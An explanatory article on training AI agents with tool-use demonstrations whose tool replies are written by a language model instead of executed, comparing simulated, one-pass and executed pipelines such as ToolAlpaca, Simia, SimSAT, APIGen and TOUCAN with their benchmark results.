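# Training AI agents on tool-use demonstrations written without running the tools

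## What a tool-use demonstration contains and who writes the tool's reply

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by operating other software, called tools. It may use them to search the web, query a database, edit a file or book a ticket. Developers teach models to do this by training them on recorded examples, many of which come from another language model. That second model is given a few samples and writes complete new episodes, including the customer's requests, the agent's actions and the tools' replies, without any tool being run. The method costs little and extends easily to tools that a developer has no access to. However, the agent learns from tool replies that a language model made up, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

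### Calls, results and traces

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes as text. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a page for developers who build on Claude models, lists its parts: an identifier, the name of the tool, and an input in the format that the tool expects. The application around the model reads the request, runs the operation and sends back text called the tool result, which many papers call an observation. The model reads the result and writes either another call or a final answer. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." It sees only a description of the tool and the text that comes back, not the tool's code. An invented result therefore reaches the model in the same form as a genuine one, which is why demonstrations can be written without running the tools.

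Suppose a customer asks an airline to move booking K7QX2M to the same flight on 4 June. The agent calls a look-up tool, get_reservation_details, with the booking code. The result gives the passenger's name, flight 418 from Boston to Seattle on 3 June, and an economy fare of $212. The agent then calls update_reservation_flights with the code, the flight number and the new date. The result confirms the change and lists a fare difference of $35. The agent tells the customer that she now flies on 4 June and that the change cost $35.

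The full record of such a task, including any reasoning the agent wrote, is a trace, and a trace used for training is a demonstration. The look-up only reads the airline's records, while the update writes to them. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) makes the same distinction between read and write tools in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that includes an airline. A value in a call or an answer is grounded if a reader can find its source in the user's request or in a result the agent had received. In the example, the code and the new date come from the customer, the flight number from the first result, and the $35 from the second. If the agent had quoted $35 before making the change, the figure would have been ungrounded, even if it later proved correct.

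Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both use this material. In SFT, a model learns to predict the tokens (words and word fragments) of example traces. In RL, the model attempts tasks itself, and the training procedure adjusts it according to a reward. A loss mask determines which tokens the model must learn to predict and which it only reads. In agent training today, tool results are commonly among the tokens the model only reads. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) they "enter the context but receive no probability", and *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states that "observations are never supervised". Under such a mask, a model that trains on the flight example practises writing the two calls and the closing message. It only reads the two results, though the number 418 in its second call would make no sense without the first result.

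### The agent's part and the tool's part

A little notation makes the division of labour exact. Let x be the request, a₁, a₂ and so on what the agent writes, and o₁, o₂ and so on the tool results. A trace is then

h = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …)

and the flight example is (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃), where a₃ is the message to the customer. Reasoning belongs to the agent's part, although some papers, *PACT* (2026) among them, give it a symbol of its own. Once the request is given, the probability of the whole example is a product of five factors:

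p(a₁ | x) · P(o₁ | x, a₁) · p(a₂ | x, a₁, o₁) · P(o₂ | x, a₁, o₁, a₂) · p(a₃ | x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂)

Three factors have the form p(a | h), the chance that the agent writes a after the history h. The other two have the form P(o | h, a), the chance that the tool returns o after that history and that call. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split and adds that the tool's part does not depend on the model's parameters. Training can make an agent more likely to look up a booking before changing it, but cannot change the airline's record for K7QX2M.

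Offline writing replaces P(o | h, a) with a language model's guess, Q(o | h, a). Even a very good guess can differ in kind from P. An airline's system looks up a record, and that record determines the reply. P spreads over several possible replies only because the agent's history does not contain the record. Q depends only on the text so far and what the language model has learned about airlines, so the model picks one of the many bookings that would fit.

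Whether an invented result is false therefore depends on what it is compared with. A made-up fare of $212 for a made-up passenger can't contradict the true fare, because there isn't one. But if the invented result allows a change that the airline's rules forbid, it misdescribes how the tool behaves, and an agent trained on it could repeat the mistake in real work. A result that contradicts an earlier result in the same trace is wrong whatever the airline's rules are.

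### Four ways to get the same reply

The most direct way to get the tool's reply is to connect the agent to the airline's live reservation system. Reservation K7QX2M must then exist or the look-up fails, and the reply is what a deployed agent would have received at that moment. The reply can go out of date, since the $35 may have changed an hour later. A correct reply also does not guarantee a correct answer. *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) includes a run in which its model queried a live weather service about the cities on a road trip from New York to Los Angeles, including Denver. The service accurately returned the weather, region and coordinates for a Denver in New York State, and the model wrongly reported this as the weather along the route.

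A developer can instead write a small program for the two tools and fill its database with invented passengers. Such a program, called a stand-in tool, keeps an explicit record of state. The passenger is fictional, but the update changes a stored row, and a later look-up will show 4 June. Traces from a live service and traces from a program like this are both executed traces, because running code returned the results. The likely errors are in how the developer models the airline. The program may leave out a rule, charge a fee that no airline charges, or never produce a certain kind of failure. The tasks written for the program can also be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page about the airline part of that test, reports known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. Those faults concern instructions and marking more than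 tool replies, but they would matter just as much in training, because developers often use an answer key to decide which traces to keep.

A simulator is a language model that receives the tool's documentation and the agent's call and writes a reply the tool might give, so no program is needed. The agent reads the reply and continues as it would with a real tool. The simulator has to guess anything the text doesn't specify, including whether the booking exists. If the customer mistypes the code, a database search finds no match, but a simulator has no list of bookings to search and can easily invent a passenger. The prompt that Tang and colleagues gave their simulator asks for error messages where appropriate, but the simulator can identify only some errors from the documentation, such as a missing parameter. The same prompt asks for realistic data and, where the request sets no limit, at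 least three items, so a simulator following it would list three flights on a route that has only one. Over a longer exchange, the simulator may also lose track of earlier changes, which is known as state drift, so that a third call shows the passenger back on 3 June.

In the fourth way, one model writes the entire trace. The writer model is shown one or more examples, which is called few-shot prompting, and then writes a new trace from the first request to the last message. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) do this "in a single generation call" in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. The writer model can make all the errors a simulator can, and no separate process receives the tool call. It can therefore misspell a parameter in the update and still write a confirmation that a real interface would not have returned. Any check has to happen in post-processing, when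 traces are automatically repaired and filtered before training. Traces from simulators and one-pass writers are both offline-written, because a language model, not a tool, produced the results.

The research literature usually draws the lines a little differently. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorPilot*, sort methods of making training data into three groups:

- Real-tool-based synthesis runs existing services. One example is TOUCAN, a collection of traces with executed tools.
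- LLM-simulated synthesis has a language model generate the interaction without the underlying tools, as in ToolACE, a set of dialogues with simulated replies.
- Synthetic-environment-based synthesis builds executable programs with a lasting state, such as a database, and a checker for each task. EnvScaler is one such system.

They say that paid access, request limits and outages make collecting demonstrations from real tools slow and expensive. They object that simulated replies, their second group, may not match what the actual tool does or how its state changes. They name no comparable drawback for executable environments, the group that includes their own system, though the faulty tasks Princeton counted may be one. The second group includes both the simulator and the one-pass writer, though only the simulator has to receive a call before it replies.

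The second group also uses invented material. In Huang and colleagues' own system, a language model writes the business specifications that guide the database tables, the tools and the initial data. The model invents an airline once, in code, so every trace uses the same airline, whereas a writer model can invent a slightly different one each time.

### What the early systems ran and what they invented

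Four papers from February to July 2023 differed widely in how much they ran the tools and how much they invented the tools' replies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview of the field, still presents three of them as landmarks.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, began with ordinary web text, so their data contained no user and no request. They showed the language model GPT-J a handful of human-written examples for each of five tools and had it propose places in the text where a call might help. For example, if a sentence reports the percentage of participants who passed a test as 400 out of 1400, the model can insert a calculator call for 400/1400 just before the percentage. They then ran the proposed calls and tested whether the results helped the model predict the words that followed. They kept a call only if the prediction error with the call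 and its result was lower, by at least a set threshold, than both the error with no call and the error with the call but no result. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

In Toolformer, the model wrote the calls and running software supplied the results. Two of the five tools, a question-answering system and a translator, were themselves language models, so a result could be wrong even though the tool had been run. The filter could miss such a mistake because it favors results that help predict the text, and a web page can contain the same mistake. Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J with the standard next-token objective on the text with calls and results inserted.

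Patil, Zhang and colleagues (May 2023) left tool results out of their demonstrations for *Gorilla*. They collected documentation for 1,645 API calls (an API is an interface through which one program uses another), all of which loaded machine-learning models from public hubs such as Hugging Face. For each call, they gave GPT-4 the documentation and three examples, and had it invent ten requests that the call would satisfy. Each demonstration paired one request with one documented call, which in the notation above is an x and an a₁ with no o₁. To grade the trained model, they parsed each call it wrote into a syntax tree and looked for a match in their collection. A match shows that the call exists and has the right main arguments, but not what would happen if anyone ran it. They write that execution is "not a focus of this paper". A model trained only this way might write the flight look-up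 correctly, but it would have had no practice in using the booking that came back.

ToolAlpaca followed in June, with almost everything in it invented. Tang and colleagues took 500 web services at random from a public list of more than 1,400 and used only their names and short introductions, so the services did not have to work. ChatGPT wrote the documentation, including the functions each tool offered and the parameters they took. Language models with different prompts then played the user, the assistant and the tool. After filtering, 3,938 traces remained, averaging 1.66 steps each and covering 426 tools.

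A human annotator examined 100 of these traces, judged 88% of the requests solvable, and accepted 92% of the tool replies and 80% of the action sequences and final outputs. The 92% is hard to interpret because ChatGPT had made up the functions as well as the replies. With no real replies for comparison, the annotator could judge only whether the text fit the documentation.

The test on 11 real services is more informative. It contained 114 tasks, graded by GPT-4. Vicuna-13B, an open model, got 12.3% of them right before training on the invented traces and 61.4% afterwards. It therefore learned a good deal from the traces that carried over to working tools, despite whatever was false in them. The trained model scored 70.0% on 100 tasks with simulated tools, 8.6 points higher than on the real ones. For GPT-3.5, which had no such training, the gap was 2.2 points. The trained model's wider gap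 may mean that invented replies prepare a model imperfectly for real ones, but a difference of this size on about a hundred tasks could also be chance.

A month later, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran real tools on invented user requests in *ToolLLM*. They gathered 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and kept 16,464 after discarding those that failed, answered slowly or returned unusable output such as raw web-page code. ChatGPT made up requests from the documentation and then tried to fulfil them by calling the live services, going back to try a different approach when one failed. This took 469,585 real calls and produced 126,486 demonstrations. According to the same paper, the data for Gorilla and ToolAlpaca involved no real calls.

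Even these executed traces differ from what the services sent. When a reply ran past 1,024 tokens, a compression step removed the fields that ChatGPT had marked as unimportant, and anything still over the limit was cut off. Qin and colleagues also selected tools that answered dependably, so their training data contains fewer broken tools than the marketplace did.

All four data sets are called "synthetic", which hides most of these differences. In *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) cite both Toolformer and ToolAlpaca as examples of learning from simulated trajectories. They also describe Toolformer's data as "template-generated", although a model proposed the calls and real software executed them. A more recent method, described in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026), also changes the order of the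 steps by running chains of tool calls first, keeping those that succeed, and only then generating user requests to fit them.

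## The case for writing demonstrations without running tools

Developers who let a language model write the tool results argue that it matters little for training whether those results are true, and rarely claim that they are. In their view, a demonstration teaches an agent when to call a tool, how to fill in the call and what to do with the reply, and a made-up booking can teach this as well as a real one. They also argue that an agent gains more from a wide variety of tools than from exact results from a few, and that real tools are often too expensive, hard to access or risky to practise on. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

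### Teaching a skill with made-up facts

Li and colleagues give an example of an invented result, in which an airline agent calls get_user_details for the customer nina_cho_7712. The simulator has the conversation so far, the tool's specification, the expected format and one reference trace, which contains no such call. It takes what it can from the reservation already on record and writes that the remaining "fields can be filled with plausible data". Its reply gives Nina Cho an email address, a home at 123 Main St in New York, a birth date of 22 March 1990, a credit card, regular membership and one reservation, T702LM.

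The agent can still learn a useful skill from a made-up profile. If the airline sets the number of free bags by membership level, the agent should read "regular" in the profile and apply the rule for regular members. If the simulator had generated "gold" instead, the next step would have been different, but the agent would still have been learning to apply the rule that matches the membership level.

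Training methods can push the model further towards the general skill. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) replace every function and parameter name in their traces with a random string. A model trained on these traces can't rely on remembered names and has to read the documentation it is given.

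*ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that the skill carries over to working tools. As in ToolAlpaca, language models played the user, the assistant and the tool, but on a far larger scale, with 26,507 APIs, many of them invented, in 390 domains. The pipeline sampled each assistant action several times and kept it only if the samples agreed. It also adjusted the difficulty to the model being trained, based on that model's average prediction error on a response. The simulated user asked for something harder if the error was too low and something easier if it was too high. Rules then checked the form of each call "without the need for actual execution", and other language models looked for invented arguments and for replies that did not fit the documentation.

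Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, was trained on these dialogues and then tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls. It scored 90.1% on the single-turn questions where the leaderboard runs the calls, against 83.0% for GPT-4o. On tasks that take several turns, it scored only 14.4%, against 21.3% for GPT-4o. No model in the published top 20 passed 26% on those tasks in September 2024, so simulated replies can't be the only reason for the low score. Still, the model did well at writing correct calls, the part of tool use that depends least on what the tool returns.

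Stronger evidence comes from *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple. Its method, SimSAT, starts from twelve domain names and uses language models to invent 65 apps with 1,062 APIs. A teacher agent worked through tasks on these apps while a simulator generated the responses to its calls, which produced 13,506 traces after filtering. The main test was AppWorld, where agents work across nine everyday apps that do not appear in the training data. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, completed 25.2% of the normal tasks before training and 74.5% afterwards. The apps in the traces were fictional, so the improvement could not have come from learning facts about them.

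Much of that gain came from the agent's side of the traces. When Lee and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning but kept the calls and results, the trained model's score fell from 74.5% to 56.1%.

But the tool results matter too, because the agent's next step depends on them. Lee and colleagues tested this with a simulator that was given only the API's specification and the current call, not the earlier steps. If an agent removes two items from a shopping cart and then requests the cart, such a simulator may well list them again. Models trained on the original traces did better than those trained on the simulator's in all 28 comparisons, across seven models and four sets of tasks. On office tasks that involve two apps, the simulator's traces even lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 63.2% to 58.4%, while the original traces raised it to 78.2%.

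Consistency within a trace therefore matters a good deal. This experiment can't measure agreement with an actual service, because none exists for those 65 apps. Training on the forgetful simulator's inconsistent traces still gave Qwen3.5-9B about two-thirds of the full gain, bringing it to 58.7% on AppWorld's normal tasks.

### Variety and exactness

An agent trained only on airline tools may learn little that applies to other software. Liu and colleagues tested this by sorting their APIs into 30 groups and drawing about 30,000 examples from 6, 14 or all 30. Accuracy on BFCL rose with the number of groups, and the trained model became notably better at recognising when none of its tools fitted the request. Lee and colleagues kept the training set at 3,524 traces while increasing the number of domains. Qwen3.5-9B's combined score on AppWorld and the office tasks rose from 62.5% with three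 domains to 67.7% with twelve.

Both experiments give evidence that variety helps, but they don't show that it matters more than exact tool results, because every trace in both had simulated replies. A developer choosing between twelve invented domains and three real ones would need an experiment that also varies whether the tool results are exact.

Developers can also get variety from working apps instead of invented replies. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 64 such apps in Python with 10,472 APIs, about as many apps as Lee and colleagues invented and almost ten times as many APIs. With 64 to 512 training tasks, models learned most when the tasks came from just eight apps. From 4,096 tasks upward, 64 apps were clearly better. Variety therefore mainly helps developers who already have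 a lot of data.

On AppWorld's harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B reached 77.0% with data from these running apps and 65.4% with SimSAT. The difference can't all be attributed to execution, because the executed data set is also much larger (5.9 billion tokens, compared with SimSAT's 149 million) and its demonstrations came from a newer teacher model. But the result is evidence against the idea that only simulation can supply enough different tools.

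The number of invented tools may also overstate how different they are. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) warns that language models tend to generate similar, undemanding tools when left to do so freely. Lee and colleagues tried to counter this by steering new tasks towards the least-used APIs, and 99.6% of their APIs appear in at least one finished trace. However, their filters disproportionately removed tasks that needed three apps, which made up 14% of generated tasks but only 6% of surviving traces, because the teacher failed at them more often.

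### Cost, access and risk

If a developer made 10,000 recordings of an agent rebooking flights on an airline's live system, each one would change a reservation, and many would incur a fee. *Gecko* (2026), which describes a simulator where agents can rehearse before acting, cites such side effects, service charges and request limits as reasons not to practise on real tools. *PhGPO* (2026), on training agents to plan long sequences of calls, also used a simulator to avoid side effects and outages. RL makes the problem worse because the agent has to attempt tasks repeatedly. *CM2* (2026) names the work of maintaining real APIs as the main obstacle to using RL for tool use.

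Access also affects what the data contain. According to *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, easily accessible APIs are often simple and read-only, while more complex services require deployment and authentication. A collection of live traces can therefore contain many weather look-ups but few order cancellations, even though mistakes in cancelling orders do more harm. With a simulator, order cancellations are as easy to include as weather look-ups.

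Writing demonstrations this way costs little. Lee and colleagues put the cost of inventing all 65 apps at under $6 and the cost of generating and filtering one trace at $0.54. They discarded almost half of their attempts, so by their figures each trace they kept cost about $0.90.

Most of these arguments are about live services, though, and a purpose-built program avoids the same problems. An agent can change bookings in an invented airline's database without affecting real passengers. Compared with such a program, offline writing saves only the work of building it and filling it with data. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026) says that custom tools take a lot of expert labor, and Lee and colleagues regard filling the databases as the harder part. Szot and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro for both. If a language model can write the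 program, offline writing saves only the difference in work between two automated processes.

### When the developer has only the specification

DiGiT-TC, a method from Crouse and colleagues, needs only tool specifications. They consider developers who know what a tool accepts and returns but can't access the system behind it. A company may refuse to give a language model access to its customer records, or the system may be too expensive to query at scale. In other cases, the tool exists only as a description that a model wrote.

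The method works backwards from the calls to the request. Given some tools and an invented user, a model writes a chain of calls in which later calls refer to the results of earlier ones. For example, one call may look up a film's showtimes and the next may book two tickets for the first showtime, whatever that turns out to be. The method keeps only the largest group of connected calls. It then chooses some of these at random to leave unstated and has a model write a request that mentions only the others. In the example, the user might ask only for two tickets, and the agent would have to work out that it should check the showtimes first.

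Because the method writes the request after the calls, the two may not match, so a model next tries to reconstruct the calls from the request alone. If the reconstructed calls lack any of the original argument values, the method drops the example. Otherwise, they replace the original calls. A simulator invents results only after this step, and those results fill in the references between calls.

Crouse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 conversations written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Llama's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 9.3% to 27.0%. In an experiment with 2,000 examples, the full method scored 24.1%, compared with 15.0% without the unstated calls and 15.9% without the recovery check. Better requests and calls thus raised the score even though the tool results were all invented, which fits the view that a model mainly learns the agent's part from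 a demonstration.

The gain didn't extend to τ²-Bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench in which the agent must also deal with a simulated customer. The average there went from 17.0% to 17.6%. Airline tasks improved from 30.0% to 38.0%, retail stayed at about 6%, and telecom fell from 14.9% to 8.8%.

One trace printed by Crouse and colleagues shows a mistake a simulator can make when it has no system to imitate. The agent tries to register an account with a made-up password when it should have called a password generator first. The registration tool replies that the call needs a numeric length between 8 and 128 and a set of options for letters, numbers and symbols. Those are the password generator's parameters, which don't belong in a registration service's error message. The method produced the message by comparing the wrong call with the right one and turning the difference into a hint.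 Crouse and colleagues acknowledge assuming that an error message exists to steer the model to the solution, which many real error messages don't do.

Crouse and colleagues also concede that where a suitable working environment exists, a method that uses it would almost certainly do better. In their own comparison, the same Llama model scores higher on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, at 69.1%, after training on APIGen-MT, a data set that came from a working environment. They suspect that a stronger writer model explains part of the gap. A program written from the specification would protect the company's records just as well, so privacy, like cost, is mainly an argument against using the live system.

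### How Simia-SFT grows traces from seeds

Simia-SFT, the one-pass method of Li and colleagues, starts from existing traces, which they call seeds. A language model rejects any seed with an unfinished task, inconsistent reasoning or the wrong format.

Each remaining seed is the only example in its prompt. The prompt also contains the tool specifications, the policy rules the agent must follow and the required input and output formats, along with instructions to create a new task that calls for similar problem-solving, use only the listed tools and roughly match the seed's length. For office tasks, it includes practical advice, such as listing a folder's contents before touching any file, because wrong file paths are a common error. GPT-5 or o4-mini, both OpenAI models, then writes the whole trace. Repeated runs on the same seeds give different traces.

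Fixed rules clean up the output. They restore missing brackets and quotation marks in the JSON, the notation used to list a call's arguments. They discard traces that call a tool outside the list or that software can't parse, and put the remaining calls into one format. Finally, they adapt the agent's standing instructions to the setting where it will be used.

None of these steps checks tool results against a database, so a result confirming a forbidden change could pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the traces remain "bounded by the synthesizer's semantic correctness".

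The researchers generated 90,000 traces for airline and retail service from about 5,000 APIGen-MT seeds. They also generated 30,000 traces for office tasks from 76 seeds, and 15,000 from 668 seeds for AgentBench, a test that covers operating-system commands, online shopping and web browsing. They trained the models to predict only the assistant's tokens.

### What the Simia scores support

The τ²-Bench scores of Qwen3-8B, in percent, were as follows.

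| Training | Airline | Retail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 31.6 | 23.8 |
| About 5,000 seeds | 22.7 | 48.7 | 35.7 |
| 90,000 Simia traces | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| Simia traces, then RL with a simulator | 49.0 | 52.9 | 51.0 |

The average score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 36.9% to 58.9% after training on Simia traces. This was higher than GPT-4o's 54.2%, but GPT-4o was already an old model by then, and GPT-5 scored 67.6% on the same test.

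Qwen3-8B scored 24 points higher on airline tasks when trained on Simia traces than when trained on the seeds, but only about 3 points higher on retail tasks, which had more than twice as many seeds. Invented traces may help most where good seeds are scarce, but two domains are too few to establish this.

The table also compares 90,000 traces with 5,000, so it doesn't separate the effect of writing traces offline from the effect of having 18 times as many. Li and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on equal numbers of seeds and invented traces. The model trained on invented traces did about as well on office tasks and AgentBench, and better on τ²-Bench. This is their best evidence, since it suggests that traces remain nearly as useful for training when a model makes up the tool results.

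However, some of the advantage of invented traces may come from using a strong writer model. In a comparison with 15,000 traces from each writer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30% on airline tasks and 40.2% on retail tasks when trained on GPT-5's traces, but only 20% and 28.7% when trained on o4-mini's. The o4-mini average, about 24%, is below the 30.4% that Qwen2.5-7B reached with the executed seed traces, so only GPT-5's invented traces beat executed ones here.

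The method also depends on the environments it is supposed to replace. The APIGen-MT seeds came from a working environment and match τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, so each new trace began from an example of real tool behaviour in the domain being tested. Li and colleagues warn that the simulation may differ from real deployments, but they do not report how often the invented results were right or how often the real tools would have accepted the calls.

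Lee and colleagues later trained seven models on the released Simia data to compare it with their own. On AppWorld, which shares no apps with the Simia data, Qwen3-14B fell from 33.2% to 6.5% on normal tasks. Lee and colleagues think the data's narrow range of apps caused the drop. On office tasks, Simia data greatly improved the two smallest models' scores on two-app work, but Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower with it (61.3%) than without it (63.2%). Li and colleagues had reported that Qwen3-8B rose from 2.0% to 44.0% on average across two-app and three-app tasks. They attributed the near-zero starting score to endless, repetitive reasoning, so much of that rise may come from the model learning to stop reasoning rather than learning to use office software.

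### Practising against a simulator

In Simia-RL, o4-mini answers the agent's tool calls, then decides whether the task succeeded and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Li and colleagues compared this with RL in the real environment of OfficeBench, a test of work across applications such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. Before RL, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.8% on two-app tasks and 27.3% on three-app tasks. RL in the real environment raised those scores to 60.8% and 28.6%, while Simia-RL raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%.

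Li and colleagues attribute the simulator's lead to its more helpful replies. The real environment returned the same short failure message whatever had gone wrong, while the simulator's replies included the reason. When a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, for instance, the agent was told so and tried another time. If they are right, the simulator did better because it differed from the real tool, which supports making simulators instructive more than making them accurate.

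The evidence is thin, however. The published percentages fit a test of about 50 tasks at each level, so the four-point lead on two-app tasks amounts to about two tasks. The office simulator's prompt also includes the task's test data, so o4-mini could consult the contents that the real environment would have used. A developer without access to the system would not have this data.

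## The case for recording only calls that were run

Developers who insist on recording only calls that were run want to rule out demonstrations in which a model writes a made-up success result for a call that no real tool would accept. If running software returned every result in a demonstration, each successful call used a tool that exists, with arguments the tool accepted.

### What a run can establish

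When an agent looks up booking K7QX2M and gets a record back, the run shows that the tool has the name the agent used, accepts a code in that format and holds data for that booking. If the agent then passes the flight number from the record to the update tool and the update succeeds, the run also shows that the first call returns something the second can use.

Running the tools gives a checker real results to compare the final answer with. This check is still needed because an agent can receive a fare difference of $35 and report $53. *HyperTool* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, first discards traces with runtime errors. It then has a language model judge several times whether the returned results support the answer, and keeps only traces that pass a majority of these judgments. If a demonstration was written without running the tools, the same judge could find that the answer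 agrees with an invented result, but not that the tool would have returned that result.

Developers can also check old traces by running them again. *TACO* (2026) re-ran every block of code in an existing set of image-analysis traces and dropped the traces whose recorded results differed from the actual output. The concern was that such traces would teach a model to "hallucinate observations".

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, measured how often plausible calls fail. They had four open models each write about 40,000 pairs of a user request and the call or calls that should answer it. A format check removed pairs that software couldn't parse or that used functions or arguments missing from the documentation. The team then ran the remaining calls, and another language model judged whether the results matched the request's purpose.

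| Writer model | Failed format check | Failed when run | Ran, but failed the last check | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 |

Among DeepSeek-Coder's well-formed pairs, 43% failed when run, and a developer who checked only the format would have kept them all. The failure rate was 9% for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the strongest of the four models. It is probably lower still for current models on single requests like these, so this argument for running calls weakens as writer models improve.

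The rejected pairs were also harmful. When Liu and colleagues added them back to the training data, both of their trained models scored lower on BFCL, and the smaller model's score fell more.

However, the APIGen training pairs contain no tool results. Each consists of a request and its calls, as in Gorilla, and Liu and colleagues ran the calls only to decide which pairs to keep. Their experiment is good evidence for running calls to filter training data, but it can't show whether a model learns more from real results than from invented ones.

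### Live tools, with the request written first

In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) kept the results. They collected 1.5 million traces from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a program that publishes a machine-readable list of its tools and runs them on request. All MCP servers describe their tools and accept calls in the same way, so one agent program can use hundreds of them without custom code for each.

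In the TOUCAN pipeline, a language model reads the tool descriptions, writes a task and lists the tools an agent is likely to need. Another model scores the task on qualities such as realism, difficulty and whether the tool results will stay the same over time. An agent then attempts the task on the live servers. Rule-based filters discard traces in which the connection failed, the agent made no call or a tool returned a failure. A further model rates the remaining traces for completeness and conciseness.

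Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 119,300 of the best traces. Qwen2.5-32B's overall BFCL score rose from 61.7% to 70.5%, and its score on multi-turn tasks from 26.4% to 46.5%. On τ²-Bench, the same model improved only from 29.4% to 31.6%.

They also added the training data to Qwen2.5-14B in stages, which gives a better idea of where the gains came from. Ordinary single-turn traces raised its BFCL score from 57.7% to 60.2%. Adding 40,000 traces in which none of the available tools fits the request and the agent rightly calls nothing raised it to 64.7%, and the remaining data brought it to 65.1%. More than half of the improvement therefore came with examples that contain no tool results, and a developer could write such examples just as well offline.

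Genuine tool results evidently don't make up for demonstrations in the wrong format. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, training on single-turn traces with genuine results lowered the 14B model's score from 44.5% to 37.0%. The model reached 48.5% only after Xu and colleagues had added the other kinds of data, with multi-turn conversations last.

### Running the calls before writing the request

A request written before the tools are run may turn out to be impossible to fulfil. Suppose a model invents a customer who wants the cheapest flight with an available window seat, but no tool reports seat availability. The developer has then paid for the request and a failed attempt before discovering the problem. Ouajdi, Giannuzzo and colleagues avoid this in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* by writing the request last, in a method they call SyntheticAgentTraceQA.

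The method begins with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing a profile of the tools, which puts each tool in one of six classes. For example, a matcher turns a company's name into an identifier, a retriever fetches data about the company, and an analyzer works on that data. The profile also records which of a tool's inputs come from earlier results and lists values that exist in the data. A language model then uses the profile to write a workflow template, a plan of one to six steps that specifies a class of tool for each.

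A search program then assigns an actual tool to each step. For a template that goes from matcher to retriever to analyzer, it might choose match_company, retrieve_financial_statement and calculate_growth. It can choose a tool T only if

P_flow(T) ⊆ V

where P_flow(T) is the set of inputs that T needs from earlier results, and V is the set of output fields that the tools chosen so far provide. After each choice, the new tool's outputs join V. The program can't put calculate_growth first, because V doesn't yet contain any financial figures. If no tool fits a step, the program goes back and changes an earlier choice. It compares the type and role of the data, since two tools may use the same parameter name for different things.

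Only the tools are fixed at this point. The method then picks values, such as a particular company and fiscal year, and runs the calls in order. If a call fails or returns nothing usable, it drops the trace. Otherwise, the language model that wrote the template checks the trace for consistency and writes three user requests for it, ranging from explicit to vague, each with reasoning and a reference answer.

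Ouajdi and colleagues produced 3,203 traces this way, of which 80.8% were valid. They report that 15% were valid for TOUCAN's request-first pipeline, and put the cost of each accepted trace at $0.05 for their method and $0.12 for TOUCAN's. Their method should have some advantage because it discards impossible plans before paying for requests. But the two pipelines also filter their traces differently, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole gap.

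A developer can also write the request last without running anything. Crouse and colleagues did so in DiGiT-TC, where the results came from a simulator. Running the calls adds proof that the company and the fiscal year are in the data, and that the chain of calls returns something.

As in DiGiT-TC, a request written after the calls may not match them. SyntheticAgentTraceQA's consistency check can't detect a mismatch because it runs before the request is written. *StateForge* (2026), which also runs the calls first, adds an audit that rejects or rebuilds a task if the description requires a change the run didn't make, or if the run made a change the description doesn't justify. If the description identifies a record indirectly, such as by one of its properties, the audit also checks that the record it identifies is the one the run changed.

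### How much the Qwen models gained

Ouajdi and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 others from the same four sets of tools. Three sets came from company systems for finance, research projects and supply chains, and the fourth was a music service with stored replies. In the table, tool-set F1 measures the overlap between the tools a model used and those in the reference trace, with 1 as a perfect match.

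| Model | Tasks answered | Reference numbers matched | Tool-set F1 | Calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 41.0% | 5.5% | 0.53 | 6.1% |
| 4B, after training | 59.5% | 9.8% | 0.57 | 0.2% |
| 9B, before training | 53.5% | 5.9% | 0.53 | 0.1% |
| 9B, after training | 86.0% | 8.3% | 0.57 | 0.1% |

These results come from training on calls and answers but not on the reasoning. When the 9B model was also trained to predict the reasoning, it answered only 17.5% of the tasks.

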